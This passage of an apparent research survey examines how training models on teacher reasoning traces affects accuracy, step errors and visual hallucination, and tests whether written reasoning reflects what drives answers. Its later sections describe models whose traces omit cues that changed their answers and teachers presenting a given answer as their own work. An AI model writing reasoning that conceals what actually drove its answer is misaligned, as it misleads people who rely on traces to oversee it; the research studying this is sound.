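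The researchers describe answer-conditioned traces as rationalizations, written backwards from a known answer. The deletion result only partly fits that description, because removing one line shouldn't repair so much if the whole trace were a backwards justification. Most of the reasoning after that line was apparently good enough to learn from, and the student's main problem was its habit of stating an answer before working it out.

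### How far the result extends

The penalty ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points among eight reasoning models that trained on their own traces. The more a model moved its answers earlier in the trace when it could see them, the more its student lost, with a correlation of 0.96. Lee and colleagues used this relationship to predict a penalty of 17.4 points for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron-8B before training it, and they measured 17.6. The sample is small, and the researchers had to exclude a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students collapsed into endless repetition. But a developer could run this check on a small batch of traces before paying for any training.

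Answer-conditioned traces also did harm when the teacher and student came from different model families. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points when trained on traces from the Nvidia model and 10.2 when trained on those from GLM-Z1-9B. In programming, where the teacher saw a reference solution and the filter ran the code, the loss was about 9 points on each of two benchmarks.

In practice, developers often show the teacher the answer only for questions it has failed. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding answer-conditioned traces for failed problems to a set of answer-blind ones. The added traces made up nearly half of the final set and lowered the student's score from 95.2 to 91.2. The loss is smaller than in the main experiment, perhaps because the student also learned something new from the problems the teacher had failed.

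The results were less discouraging for a weaker starting model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 79.6 before training, 89.7 after training on answer-blind traces and 82.4 after training on answer-conditioned ones. The answer-conditioned traces still helped, but they produced less than a third of the gain from answer-blind traces. Showing the teacher the answer may have remained common because developers who compare the student only with its starting point see an improvement.

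Showing the teacher the answer did not clearly lower students' scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. The answer-conditioned Qwen3-8B student scored 54.0 on MMLU and 40.2 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 54.8 and 37.6 for the other student. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that such questions need little derivation. This fits MMLU better than GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level questions often require calculation. Both students also trained only on mathematics, so the result shows that the harm did not spread to multiple-choice tests, but it leaves open what happens when the training questions are themselves multiple-choice.

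### Teachers that follow a wrong answer

If a teacher uses the given answer only to check its own work, a wrong answer should make little difference to its conclusions. In July 2026, Ma, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *One Student, Many Teachers* by replacing the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a randomly chosen wrong one. The teacher gave the planted answer on 59.1% of 44 science questions and 62.5% of 40 biology questions, compared with about 14% expected by chance. A second teacher, which had a trained prompt for the subject but no answer, gave the same wrong options at about the chance rate.

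With so few questions, the true rates could easily be 15 points higher or lower. The teacher was also a small model, apparently Qwen3-1.7B, and a stronger one might reject wrong answers more often. GPT-4o sometimes rejected wrong annotations when Zhang and colleagues used a prompt that allowed disagreement. The test also doesn't measure how much a student is harmed by learning from what the teacher writes. Still, it suggests that some teachers will often go along with faulty reference answers.

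Ma and colleagues warn against using teachers that see the answer, but they used one because two of their training sets had no reasoning. They gave a 235-billion-parameter model the verified answers and asked it to write the missing reasoning.

A legal study from August 2026 supports the idea that the instruction matters. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained models to predict the outcome of Chinese criminal cases. Their teacher saw the case and the real judgment and wrote a rationale in four steps: the facts, the applicable law, the charge and the sentence. In early experiments, a prompt without constraints produced explanations that worked backwards from the verdict. The researchers compared it with a prompt that also revealed the judgment but required the four steps in order.

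After fine-tuning, the students differed little in predicting the length of the sentence, scoring 0.404 and 0.422, or errors of roughly 30% and 29%. After reinforcement learning, they scored 0.522 and 0.551. The gap was much larger when legal experts changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the grade of an injury or the quantity of a drug. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on forward-reasoned rationales changed its prediction in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, up from 61% before that stage. The other model did so 60% of the time, even after reinforcement learning.

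Kang and colleagues' experiment shows that students trained on two different sets of rationales can reach similar accuracy but respond very differently to the facts. It can't show what harm revealing the judgment did, because it had no group in which the teacher wrote rationales without seeing the judgment.

### How a correct trace can harm while a wrong one helps

These findings seem to clash with those of Yu and colleagues, whose students kept about 95% of the benefit when they trained on traces with wrong answers. The umbrella chart shows how both can be true. Take two traces:

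- "The February bar reaches 45. The March bar reaches 25. The difference is 45 − 25 = 30."
- "The difference should be 20. The February bar reaches 45. The March bar reaches 25, so the difference is indeed 20."

The first rationale is wrong, and a filter would discard it. But only one number in it is bad, and a student that learns from it still practises reading two bars and then subtracting. Everything in the second rationale is true, but its first sentence trains the student to give the difference before it has written down either reading. The teacher could do this because the answer was in its prompt, whereas the student has only the chart and will guess the difference at test time. Since the later steps in its training data always agreed with the opening number, the student has also learned to make its later steps agree with whatever number it gives first.

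Yu and colleagues' wrong traces came from P(r | q), so the teacher wrote them without seeing the answer, as the student must at test time. The harmful correct traces came from P(r | q, a), where the teacher had seen the answer. The deleted-line experiment fits this account well, as does Li and colleagues' finding that the order of steps matters more than their content.

Some of the conflict also comes from different baselines. The student models in Yu and colleagues' study started at between 7% and 20%, so almost any coherent trace could improve them. Qwen3-8B started at 95%, which left little room to improve and a lot of room to get worse. "Harm" here mostly means doing worse than with answer-blind traces. To compare the two kinds of flawed trace directly, someone would have to train the same student on answer-blind traces with wrong answers and on answer-conditioned traces with right ones.

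### What this means for images

All of these experiments used text alone. *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2026) provides the nearest evidence with images. It applied STaR, including its hints, to multiple-choice questions about pictures in four subjects. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, STaR beat training on answers alone in all four subjects, by 5.6 points on average. For the stronger Qwen2-VL-7B, STaR did better in two subjects and worse in two, with no difference on average. This resembles the pattern in mathematics, where a weak student gained from answer-conditioned traces and a strong one did not.

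Sharma and colleagues also trained LLaVA on its own traces without hints, keeping those with correct answers. That version scored 49.8% on language questions and 62.4% on common sense, against 48.8% and 65.0% for STaR. The comparison is rough because the two methods used different trace formats, but it shows no sign of a large penalty from hints. Checking the captions made a much bigger difference. Scores rose to 60.7% and 69.5% when the researchers discarded traces whose caption did not match the picture, or the text a recognition program found in it. In the paper's examples, models trained without this check describe objects that aren't in the picture, whether or not the method used hints.

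LLaVA-CoT resembles the harmful condition in one important way, since its prompt told GPT-4o to match the given answer. GPT-4o also came from a different family than the student, and the penalty survived that change in mathematics. But several things make a loss of 16 points unlikely:

- The four-stage format puts the answer last, after a plan and a caption. That works much like an instruction to derive first.
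- The student began weak, so it had more to gain.
- About a third of the training pairs came from A-OKVQA, AI2D and ScienceQA, which are multiple-choice, as are several of the benchmarks.
- The models in the mathematics experiments reason at great length, with typical traces of around 20,000 characters. GPT-4o's explanations are short and contain little trial and error that the answer could suppress.

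Showing the teacher the correct answer seems most likely to have a hidden downside in mathematics. LLaVA-CoT improved most there, so its traces clearly helped, but traces written without seeing the answer might have helped more. An easy first check would be to count how often the answer appears in the SUMMARY or CAPTION stage. These counts would need careful interpretation, because the answer to a chart question may be a number that belongs in the caption.

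The other danger is that the teacher describes visual details it can't detect. The design of the mathematics experiment ruled this out, but it may be the more serious of the two dangers for images.

Developers still reveal the answer to the teacher. In their November 2026 recipe, Nguyen and colleagues gave it to the models that wrote their imitation traces. Those models could reject the reference answer, which LLaVA-CoT's prompt did not allow GPT-4o to do. The pipeline dropped traces that rejected the answer and traces that mentioned having been given one. Such a filter catches a phrase like "the provided answer is 20" but would miss "the difference should be 20", and lines of the second kind caused most of the harm in mathematics.

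Nguyen and colleagues did not train a comparison student on traces written without access to the answer. In another project, Qwen3-8B did not get worse when trained to imitate its own traces of this kind. Showing the teacher the answer is therefore a plausible cause of the decline in science and mathematics that Nguyen and colleagues saw in their students, though the two projects differ in many other respects.

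### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test on images would examine the two dangers separately. It could use computer-generated scenes, or charts drawn from known tables, so that a program could check every count and chart reading in a trace.

The first part would use questions that the teacher can answer unaided. One student would train on traces written without seeing the answer, one on traces from a teacher told to reach the given answer, and one on traces from a teacher told to derive the given answer first. Any difference in the students' performance would come from how the traces were written.

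The second part would use questions that the teacher gets wrong. Two students would train on the answer-blind set. The first would also train on answer-conditioned traces for these questions, and the second on the same number of extra answer-blind traces for questions the teacher can solve. If the first student made more false statements about new pictures than the second, it would probably be because it had learned to report things its teacher never saw.

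Both parts would need a weak student and a strong one, because the mathematics results depend so much on how strong the student is at the start. Asking each test question with and without answer options would show whether the multiple-choice format prevents the damage or only hides it. With 2,000 test questions, the sampling error on the difference between two students is about three points either way. That is small enough to detect a penalty like the one in mathematics, but detecting a loss of a point or two would take many more questions and several training runs.

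## Audits of the reasoning that trained models write

A student model can answer more questions correctly and still describe things that aren't in the image. Audits look for such errors by grading each step of a reasoning trace. Another model usually does the grading, because people grade slowly and some subjects need an expert.

### Medical reasoning before and after imitation

The clearest before-and-after audit uses only text. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, had a DeepSeek-V3 model write explanations for US medical licensing exam questions from MedQA. They kept the explanations with correct answers and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them.

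The original and trained models then answered 1,273 test questions. The researchers split one reply per question into steps and gave each step to the judge, Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The judge received the question, the answer key and the single step, and was told to ignore how fluent or confident the wording was. It labelled each step correct, wrong or uncertain. The error rate is the share of steps labelled wrong, excluding the uncertain ones.

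Training improved the usual measures. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4% when each model answered every question 64 times and its most frequent answer counted. The model's confidence also became a better guide to whether it was right. But the step error rate rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher's own steps.

In the published counts, a typical reply from the original model had about 5.6 correct steps and 2.4 wrong ones, while one from the trained model had about 3.2 of each. Training added less than one wrong step per reply and removed more than two correct ones. Some of the missing correct steps may have been easy, such as repeating a symptom from the question. They weren't only headings, because the gap in the share of correct steps was still 17 points when the researchers left out structural steps.

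The gap also remained when both models chose the right option. On those 784 questions, the judge marked 37.5% of the student's steps wrong, compared with 22.1% of the other model's. A filter that checks only final answers would therefore pass the student's traces on to the next model despite the errors the judge found.

A clinical expert reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The estimated error rates were 27.4% for the original model, 40.7% for the trained one and 2.4% for the teacher. The ranking matches Kimi's, but the sample was small and had only one reviewer. If the steps were divided evenly among the three models, the 13-point gap between the original and trained models would have a margin of error of nearly 20 points.

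Accuracy could rise while the steps got worse because the student mostly became better at choosing among answers it already produced before training. In the vote, it got 159 questions right that the original model had gotten wrong. In 123 of these, the right option had been the original model's second most frequent answer. Of the 48 questions where the original model never chose the right option in 64 attempts, the student got only 7 right. Yu and colleagues' students improved at mathematics in much the same way.

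After training, the model had a higher overall error rate but used cautious words such as "may" about as often as before, so readers would get little warning of the extra errors. A step with such a word was still more likely to be wrong than one without.

### Where the effect stops

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other student models and subjects. Accuracy in this table is based on one reply per question, and the medical rows use 500 MedQA questions.

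| Student | Subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Step errors before | Step errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 71.6 | 76.6 | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Medicine | 74.6 | 80.8 | 31.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Medicine | 81.8 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medicine | 66.8 | 73.6 | 31.2 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Medicine | 48.6 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.4 | 92.6 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
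| Qwen3-8B | School science (ARC-Challenge) | 92.6 | 94.6 | 9.2 | 8.6 |

The larger Qwen students lost less, and the weakest student, Mistral-7B, improved on both measures. In school science, nothing much changed.

A weaker teacher seemed to do less harm. When Qwen3-8B imitated Qwen3-14B instead of the DeepSeek model, its accuracy by vote rose only to 78.8%, and its step error rate rose to 41.1%, about half the increase seen with the DeepSeek model. This fits the argument that a teacher that knows more than its student trains the student to make claims it can't support. However, the two teachers' students differed little under two other judges. With GLM-4-32B as the judge, the error rates were 17.3% for the stronger teacher's student and 15.6% for the weaker one's. With Hunyuan-A13B, they were 26.0% and 26.4%.

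The mathematics result is also less of an exception than it looks, because the student's step error rate rose from 6.7% to 11.3% after training, a proportional increase similar to the one in medicine. Jiang and colleagues treat mathematics as a boundary case because the teacher's error rate, 8.8%, was higher than the original student's. The judge was uncertain about 13.5% of the trained student's steps. If all of those were correct, the increase shrinks from 4.6 percentage points to 3.1.

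The researchers propose that steps get worse when a short answer barely constrains a rich explanation and the student is good enough to copy the form of an expert's explanation without having all the knowledge behind it. For example, the letter of a multiple-choice option shows only which diagnosis the model chose, so it cannot confirm the mechanisms, test results and rejected alternatives in the model's explanation. On this account, Mistral-7B was weak enough that the traces supplied knowledge it needed, and steps in school science did not get worse because explanations there are short and closely tied to the answer.

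### Do questions about images meet the condition?

Many of them probably do. On the umbrella chart, the answer 20 fits eight different pairs of readings. A yes-or-no answer about a photograph constrains even less, since it could follow a dozen claims about colours, positions and objects without confirming any of them. LLaVA-CoT's format makes this worse by asking for a caption before every answer, even a one-word one. LLaVA-CoT also had a student that could write fluently and a teacher with better vision.

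A student model must have stored any medical fact it needs during training, but it can look at an image while describing part of it. The problem should therefore be worst for details that the student's image encoder can't resolve, and mild for large, clearly visible objects. It should also be milder in tasks where a wrong reading usually makes the answer wrong, such as long geometry problems. Multiple-choice questions about photographs are most similar to the medical case.

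Testing this would require running the same audit on images, using one student model before and after it is trained to imitate a teacher's reasoning. The image studies below come close in different ways, but none isolates the effect of imitation like this.

### Reasoning models and the models they came from

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning-trained vision-language models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from, using five benchmarks that mainly test perception. These benchmarks usually count a wrong answer as a hallucination, meaning a claim that conflicts with the image, so the scores measure the answers and not the reasoning steps.

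All eight reasoning models did worse than their base models. The researchers also compared models by training method on four benchmarks. The base model scored highest, followed by models trained only with rewards, and then by models that had imitated reasoning traces before reward training.

The scores of individual models show that this ranking rests on few comparisons. Liu and colleagues also built a test of 1,000 questions, half on perception and half on reasoning. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter models.

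| Model | Imitation first? | Training examples | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | Yes | 157,000 | 55.7 | 44.2 |
| OpenVLThinker | Yes | 50,000 | 59.2 | 48.9 |
| MM-R1 | No | 6,000 | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| MM-Eureka | No | 15,000 | 62.0 | 54.0 |
| Ocean-R1 | No | 83,000 | 62.3 | 51.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL | No | 70,000 | 63.3 | 50.4 |

The two models that imitated traces have the lowest scores in both columns. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, though, the one that imitated traces scored 50.6% on perception, which falls between the scores of two models trained by reward alone (48.7% and 52.8%).

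The training data differ in source and subject as well as quantity. R1-Onevision learned from traces by a model that never saw the pictures, while MM-R1 trained only on mathematics. Any of these differences could affect perception. Liu and colleagues did not retrain any of the models and acknowledge that their conclusions are observational.

Some of the loss may come from writing out reasoning at all. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' direct answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning. On perception questions, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-72B from 75.4% to 68.9% and that of InternVL2.5-8B from 64.2% to 57.3%. Neither model had special training to reason, so a reasoning model could score below its base model on perception simply because it writes more before answering.

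### Attention and the length of a trace

Liu and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' attention. For each new token, a model distributes attention weights that add up to 1 over the tokens before it, so the share on visual tokens is a rough measure of how much the model uses the image. The reasoning model gave less weight than the base model to visual tokens, especially in the deeper layers, and more to the instruction. Longer reasoning reduced the visual share further. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used 300 photographs, also found less attention to the image in reasoning models.

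A falling share of attention on the image doesn't necessarily mean that a model has stopped using it. If a model spread its attention evenly over 784 visual tokens and 100 text tokens, the image would get 89% of it. After another 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the image would get only 42%, even though attention was still spread evenly. The model can also use visual information indirectly, by reading a description it has already written, so Sinha and colleagues treat attention as a proxy for direct access to the image. The measure also doesn't apply directly to LLaVA-CoT, because the cross-attention layers in its base model divide their attention among image tokens only.

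Liu and colleagues changed the length of a model's reasoning directly. They recorded its internal activations during long and short traces, then added a multiple of the average difference between the two to its activations as it wrote. Accuracy generally rose with length and then fell. Mathematics questions benefited from longer traces, while perception questions did best with short or moderate ones.

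Even on perception questions, the model did worst when it kept the format of a trace but wrote no reasoning. Some written reasoning therefore helped these models answer such questions, and may have helped them perceive the images, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off between reasoning and perception. Alternatively, a model trained to reason every time may just do badly when something prevents it from doing so.

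### Scoring the visual claims in a trace

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, graded the steps themselves. Their procedure needs no reference answers or extra training:

1. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, writes a detailed description of the image.
2. It splits the trace into steps and labels each one as perception, if it makes a claim about the image, or as reasoning.
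3. It decides whether the image supports each perception step.

The resulting score is

$$\text{unfaithful perception rate} = \frac{\text{perception steps the image does not support}}{\text{all perception steps}}$$

Despite its name, this rate measures grounding, not faithfulness. The umbrella trace that misreads both bars and still answers 20 would have a rate of 100%.

The researchers applied the measure to four of the models Liu and colleagues had tested. They also tried a repair in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged unsupported steps and the model had up to three attempts to rewrite each one. The scores are for MMVP, a set of questions about visual details that models often confuse.

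| Model | Imitation first? | Unsupported steps | Accuracy | Unsupported steps after repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | Yes | 11.8 | 50.7 | 2.3 | 47.7 |
| ThinkLite-VL | No | 8.4 | 35.0 | 1.7 | 39.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | No | 8.2 | 41.3 | 1.4 | 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka | No | 6.9 | 30.7 | 3.1 | 37.3 |

The only model that had imitated traces made the most unsupported claims, which supports the worry about imitation. It also had the best accuracy by more than nine points, so a ranking by accuracy would have put the model with the least reliable descriptions first. Liu and colleagues, however, had found it worse at perception than the other three. Four models are too few to draw much from either result about imitation in general.

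The rate depended more on the kind of question than on the model. ThinkLite-VL's rate was 8.4% on MMVP, 13.4% on the perception questions of MMEvalPro and 22.0% on HallusionBench.

Repairing the steps usually raised accuracy, by as much as nine points for ThinkLite-VL on HallusionBench. But the effect depended heavily on which model flagged the unsupported steps, so these gains don't establish that better-grounded steps lead to better answers. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B did the flagging instead of Claude, the unsupported rate on MMVP fell to 2.1%, nearly as low as with Claude, but accuracy fell from 35.0% to 32.0%. Flagging a step also gives the model being repaired information about the picture, so part of the gain with Claude may come from Claude's better vision.

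About 40% of the 5,532 flagged steps were still unsupported after three attempts. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the visual knowledge to write a correct description here. If so, it was making definite claims about details it couldn't make out, as the theory predicts for a student whose teacher sees more. But the experiment used models trained in different ways, so its results can't show that imitation caused the habit.

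### Where invented details enter

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a trace contain hallucinations. They divided traces into segments that stayed close to the image and segments that moved by association. On the umbrella chart, an associative step might be "Umbrella sales usually drop in spring, so the March bar must be low." GPT-5 proposed the labels, and three graduate-level annotators checked them. In R1-Onevision's traces, the associative segments contained about five times as many hallucinations as the segments that stayed close to the image.

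This may be partly circular, because a segment that mentions things outside the picture is more likely to look associative. The researchers therefore looked for a signal inside the model that doesn't depend on the labels. They applied the model's output layer to the final vector for each of the m visual tokens, to see how strongly that part of the image suggested a given word y, and combined the resulting probabilities p_i(y) into a "visual entropy":

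$$E(y) = -\frac{1}{\log m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(y) \log p_i(y)$$

The score was clearly higher in associative segments. When the researchers made high-scoring words less likely during text generation, the share of GRIT-3B's image descriptions with an invented object fell from 23.8% to 16.0%. The score's meaning is less clear than its name suggests. A high score can't simply mean a lack of visual support, because a word that no part of the image suggests has probabilities near zero and therefore a score near zero.

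Ma and colleagues also found a correlation above 0.96 between invented details in the reasoning and invented details in the answer. Fang and colleagues examined the same link by asking reasoning models to describe photographs and checking the objects they named against a list of what was there. Answers almost never contained invented objects when the reasoning trace had none, but most did when the trace had some, a higher rate than in the base model's answers.

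Both studies conclude that errors spread from the trace to the answer. That is plausible, but the task makes the link look stronger than it might be on other tasks. When a model is asked for a description, its answer can repeat the trace almost word for word. An easy photograph also tends to produce a trace and an answer without errors, even if neither affects the other. The link should be weaker where misreadings can cancel out, as on the umbrella chart.

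Fang and colleagues also trained models to prefer corrected versions of their own reasoning, in which Alibaba's Qwen3-VL had fixed invented details, over the originals. Combined with a step that removed uninformative words, this training lowered the share of descriptions with invented objects in all five models tested, by between 1.7 and 5.4 percentage points. The training also favoured correct final answers, so the drop can't be attributed to the corrected reasoning alone.

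Their results don't consistently favour models that skipped imitation. Before this extra training, R1-Onevision invented objects in 36.7% of its descriptions, compared with 44.0% for MM-Eureka and 41.7% for ThinkLite-VL, both of which had learned by reward alone. The order reversed on AMBER, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, where R1-Onevision was right 81.5% of the time, ThinkLite-VL 82.3% and MM-Eureka 83.3%.

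### Evidence that reasoning training can help perception

LLaVA-CoT is a counterexample to the claim that imitating traces always makes hallucination worse. It scored 7.5 points higher than its base model on HallusionBench, and most of that gain came from the traces and tags. However, HallusionBench grades answers, and many of its questions require comparison or inference as well as seeing the image clearly, so a model could improve its score without describing images any better.

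*MME-CoT* audited the reasoning steps written by LLaVA-CoT and other models. Human annotators used drafts from GPT-4o to prepare key steps and a reference description for each of 837 reasoning questions. GPT-4o then split each model's reply into steps and compared them with this material. Precision is the share of a model's steps that are correct, and recall is the share of the key steps that appear in its reply.

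| Model | Precision, image descriptions | Precision, conclusions | Recall, image descriptions | Recall, conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 75.6 | 46.2 | 35.8 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.3 | 81.4 | 64.3 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 67.2 | 70.3 | 57.1 | 42.2 |
| QVQ-72B | 73.9 | 77.5 | 60.1 | 48.9 |

LLaVA-CoT's image descriptions were about as accurate as its teacher's. A student that had learned to invent the details its teacher could see would probably have been less accurate. But the descriptions left out nearly two-thirds of the visual facts the questions required. The caption in LLaVA-CoT's parking example also mentions visible numbers without giving any. A vague description is seldom false, so precision alone makes such a model look better than it is. More than half of LLaVA-CoT's conclusions were wrong.

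The benchmark didn't include LLaVA-CoT's base model, so these figures can't show how imitation changed it. The last two rows can be compared as before and after, because Alibaba built QVQ by training Qwen2-VL-72B to reason at length. Its image descriptions and conclusions became more accurate and more complete, which is the opposite of the medical result. QVQ is far larger than Qwen3-8B, and the medical audit also found less damage in larger students. The benchmark doesn't show how much of QVQ's training was imitation.

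False descriptions don't always hurt the answer either. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* makes this observation about visual reasoning in general, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *HIVE* that hallucinated captions can even help. They generated several captions for each image, used a panel of detectors to sort them into faithful and hallucinated ones, and gave models the image with one caption of one kind or the other. Accuracy was higher with the hallucinated caption in 14 of 16 comparisons across four image tasks and four models. The largest gain was 17.2 points, for Claude 3 Sonnet on PlantVillage, a set of images of diseased leaves.

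The likely explanation is that He and colleagues count anything the input can't verify as a hallucination, including speculative guesses about what a picture shows. A caption that names a possible leaf disease could count as a hallucination and still be right, or at least point the model towards the right question. Such a guess is very different from misreading 45 as 55. The captions also came from outside the model's own reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about errors a student makes in its own trace.

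### How far to trust a model judge

Jiang, Peng and colleagues compared two judges on the same medical steps and found a kappa of 0.434, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges also differed greatly in strictness. Kimi found errors in 30.6% of the original student's steps, while GLM-4-32B found errors in 9.7%. Every judge gave the trained student a higher error rate than the original, by between 7.7 and 19.8 points, so the increase is much more certain than its size.

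Even the direction of the gap depends on how uncertain steps are counted. Kimi left about 9% of steps unlabeled, while the two smaller judges left 52% to 76% unlabeled. Counting every uncertain step as correct would shrink the gap to 1.6 points with GLM-4-32B and 0.25 with Hunyuan-A13B, but leave it at about 18 with Kimi. The finding therefore relies heavily on one strong judge, and its main independent support is the clinician's small review. The answer key didn't produce the gap, because when Kimi judged 500 questions without the key, the error rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%.

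Judging reasoning about images is harder because the judge can misread the images too. Uppaal and colleagues compared model judges with two human annotators on 300 traces. Claude Sonnet 4's counts of perception steps had a correlation of 0.93 with the annotators' counts. For unsupported steps, the highest correlation for any judge was 0.69, and Claude's was only 0.56 on school science questions. These correlations compare counts per trace, so a judge that flagged the right number of steps but the wrong ones would still score well. Asking Claude to justify each label lowered the correlation to 0.65.

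A judge may also favour text like its own. In *MME-CoT*, GPT-4o graded both itself and its student, LLaVA-CoT. The human annotations limit how much this could distort the scores, but GPT-4o still decided whether each description matched the annotations. In the repair experiment, one Claude model flagged the bad steps and another measured the improvement, so any visual mistakes both models make would go unnoticed.

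## Tests of whether the written reasoning drives the answer

Researchers mostly use two kinds of experiment to test whether a trace affected the answer.

In a cue test, the researcher adds something to the input that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is 25. Suppose a model answers the umbrella question with 20 without the note and 25 with it. If its trace reaches 25 by misreading the bars and never mentions the note, the trace is unfaithful because it leaves out what changed the answer.

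In an intervention test, the researcher changes the trace, for example by cutting it off after the first reading or replacing "45" with "55", and has the model finish. If the answer changes to match, the model was using the text.

A cue test assumes that the cue caused the answer to change. Answers also vary by chance, so establishing the cause takes many questions or repeated attempts. The test also covers only one influence, and a model could mention the cue even if the rest of its written reasoning had no effect on the answer. An intervention test assumes that the model treats the altered text like its own. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the altered step, or it may have detected the error and corrected for it.

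Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, raise another objection to interventions: a hidden factor could produce both the trace and the answer. A model might compute 45 and 25 internally, write them down, and then answer from the internal values. Editing the trace would not change the answer, even though the trace correctly stated the values that determined it.

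### Cues in the question and in the picture

Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore used cue tests. They tested 12 vision-language models, including LLaVA-CoT, on 100 questions from the benchmark CV-Bench. Each question asks which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera. The researchers used six cues:

| Kind of cue | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | A note that gives an answer | The same kind of note, written on the picture |
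| Marking | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Position | The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

Every question had two versions, one in which the cue favoured the right answer and one in which it favoured the wrong one. The difference in accuracy between them shows how strongly the cue moves a model. Let a be the number of questions a model gets right only with the helpful cue, and b the number it gets right only with the misleading one. The researchers tested for a real effect with

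$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

If a is 20 and b is 5, this gives 9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

For cues that passed this test, GPT-4.1 sorted the traces into three classes: those that gave the cue as at least part of the reason for the answer, those that mentioned the cue but set it aside, and those that left it out. Only the first class counted as faithful. The researchers calculated mention rates from questions that a model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one.

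Four models trained by reinforcement learning (QVQ-72B, o4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) mentioned the cues much more often than the other models, and the cues affected their accuracy less. LLaVA-CoT and the ordinary instruction-tuned models effectively never mentioned a cue, however strongly it affected them. But these rates are based on small counts. If a cue changed 30 answers and none of the traces mentioned it, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

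Worked examples in the prompt made little difference. The models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned the cue no more often, even when it pointed to the right answer in all 25 examples.

These models also mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones. They mentioned hints more often than markings, and almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the side an object was on. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest this is because a hint, unlike a thick box, can pass as a sensible reason for an answer.

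A cue's subtlety may matter more than whether it is in the image. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) moved written hints from the prompt into the image. For most wordings, this changed neither the hint's influence nor how easily another model could detect that influence in the reasoning trace.

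### One imitation-trained model, or two

Balasubramanian and colleagues class two of the models they tested, LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1, as trained by imitation. This looks wrong for VLM-R1. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a framework for reinforcement learning with GRPO that rewards a model for locating objects in pictures. They also fine-tuned some models on labelled examples for comparison. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't specify which version they tested, but the name VLM-R1 normally refers to the models trained by reinforcement learning.

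If they tested one of those, LLaVA-CoT is the only imitation-trained model in the study, and at least one model trained by reinforcement learning left the cues out of its reasoning as often as LLaVA-CoT did. In that case, model size could explain part of the contrast, since QVQ has 72 billion parameters and the other three are commercial models, while Shen and colleagues worked mainly with a 3-billion-parameter model.

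Imitation of GPT-4o also can't explain why LLaVA-CoT leaves hints out of its reasoning, because its base model left them out about as often. The training data could still have encouraged the habit, because the prompt used to generate it gave GPT-4o the answer to every question, which was in effect a hint, and had GPT-4o present that answer as its own work.

A second experiment gives a different picture of LLaVA-CoT. It used two datasets in which an irrelevant feature often goes with the right answer. In Waterbirds, the task is to classify a bird as a water bird or a land bird, and some pictures show it against the wrong background. In CelebA, the task is to decide whether a celebrity is blond, and blond hair is more common among the women. Four of the models show the range of results, in percent:

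| Model | Waterbirds accuracy, matching background | Waterbirds accuracy, wrong background | Traces that give the background as a reason | CelebA traces that give gender as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B (LLaVA-CoT's base model) | 97 | 49 | 41 | 0 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95 | 36 | 94 | 0 |
| QVQ-72B | 96 | 62 | 88 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 90 | 70 | 0 |

LLaVA-CoT mentioned the background more often than any other model in the study and more than twice as often as its base model. Training on the teacher's reasoning apparently made the background's influence more visible in the trace, while accuracy on images with the wrong background fell from 49% to 36%. The extra mentions may come from the CAPTION stage, which describes the scene before the reasoning starts. On CelebA, LLaVA-CoT was 7 points less accurate when hair colour went against the usual pattern for the person's gender,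 but it never gave gender as a reason. How often a model mentions one cue is therefore weak evidence of how often it will mention another.

### Traces that argue for one answer and give another

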